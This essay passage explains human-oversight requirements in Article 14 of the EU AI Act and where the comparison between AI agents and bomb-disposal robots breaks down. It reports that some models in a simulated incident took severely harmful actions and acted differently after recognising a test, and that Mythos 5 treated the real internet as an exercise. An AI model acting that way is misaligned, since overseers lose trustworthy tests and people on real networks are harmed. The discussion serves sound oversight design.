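Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, level of autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

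The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is weak protection against a bias that training and instructions don't prevent. The article sets no minimum rate at which people must catch errors. A developer could give overseers every power the article lists and still get approvals like those in Anthropic's experiment, so an assessor should ask for measurements as well as a description of the controls.

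For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Both people may miss the same thing, as two technicians watching the same video might.

The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's bomb-disposal robot falls outside it. A police robot isn't automatically exempt, but Article 14, on human oversight, applies to it only if it is high-risk. Being an agent doesn't by itself make a programming agent high-risk, because the classification depends largely on how the system is used.

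The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the application date for the high-risk uses it lists, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text gives the dates that now apply to the article.

### Where the comparison misleads

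A sceptic could say that comparing software agents with bomb-disposal robots does more harm than good. The robot is one machine in one place, its operator can see much of what it is doing on video, and everyone knows which object is dangerous. An agent's work is spread over files, servers and messages, and even a complete log may be useless to someone with ten seconds to read it. A designer who thinks of the agent as a robot may assume that an approval button and a stop button are enough.

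The scale is different too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Every control scheme for a bomb-disposal robot relies on the same assumption when the robot is near the device, where it can wait for its operator. A thousand agents changing shared records can't all wait for one person, and inspecting any single agent may not reveal a fault in how they work together.

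There are good reasons not to apply findings about bomb-disposal robots directly to partially autonomous AI, but decades of work on human supervision are still worth using because the people in the two settings are much alike. Technicians, pilots and programmers all have limited attention. The robot research predicted that people asked for frequent approvals would start to give them carelessly, and the data from software agents fit that prediction.

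The comparison between bomb-disposal robots and language models is weakest in testing. An EOD team can give a robot's motion planner a bad arm path and expect it to respond as it would on a real job, whereas a language model may respond to signs that it is being tested. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour on a real network could therefore be better or worse than the 30% figure suggests.

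Mythos 5 had made the opposite mistake by treating the real internet as part of an exercise. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will be careful whenever the stakes are real, or that a clean test record is as strong evidence as it would be for a robot's stop circuit. Even 300 clean runs support a failure rate below 1% only if the agent behaves in service as it did in the test. The network block and the cancellation of access keys don't depend on how the model interprets its surroundings, so a team can test them thousands of times and rely on the measured failure rate.
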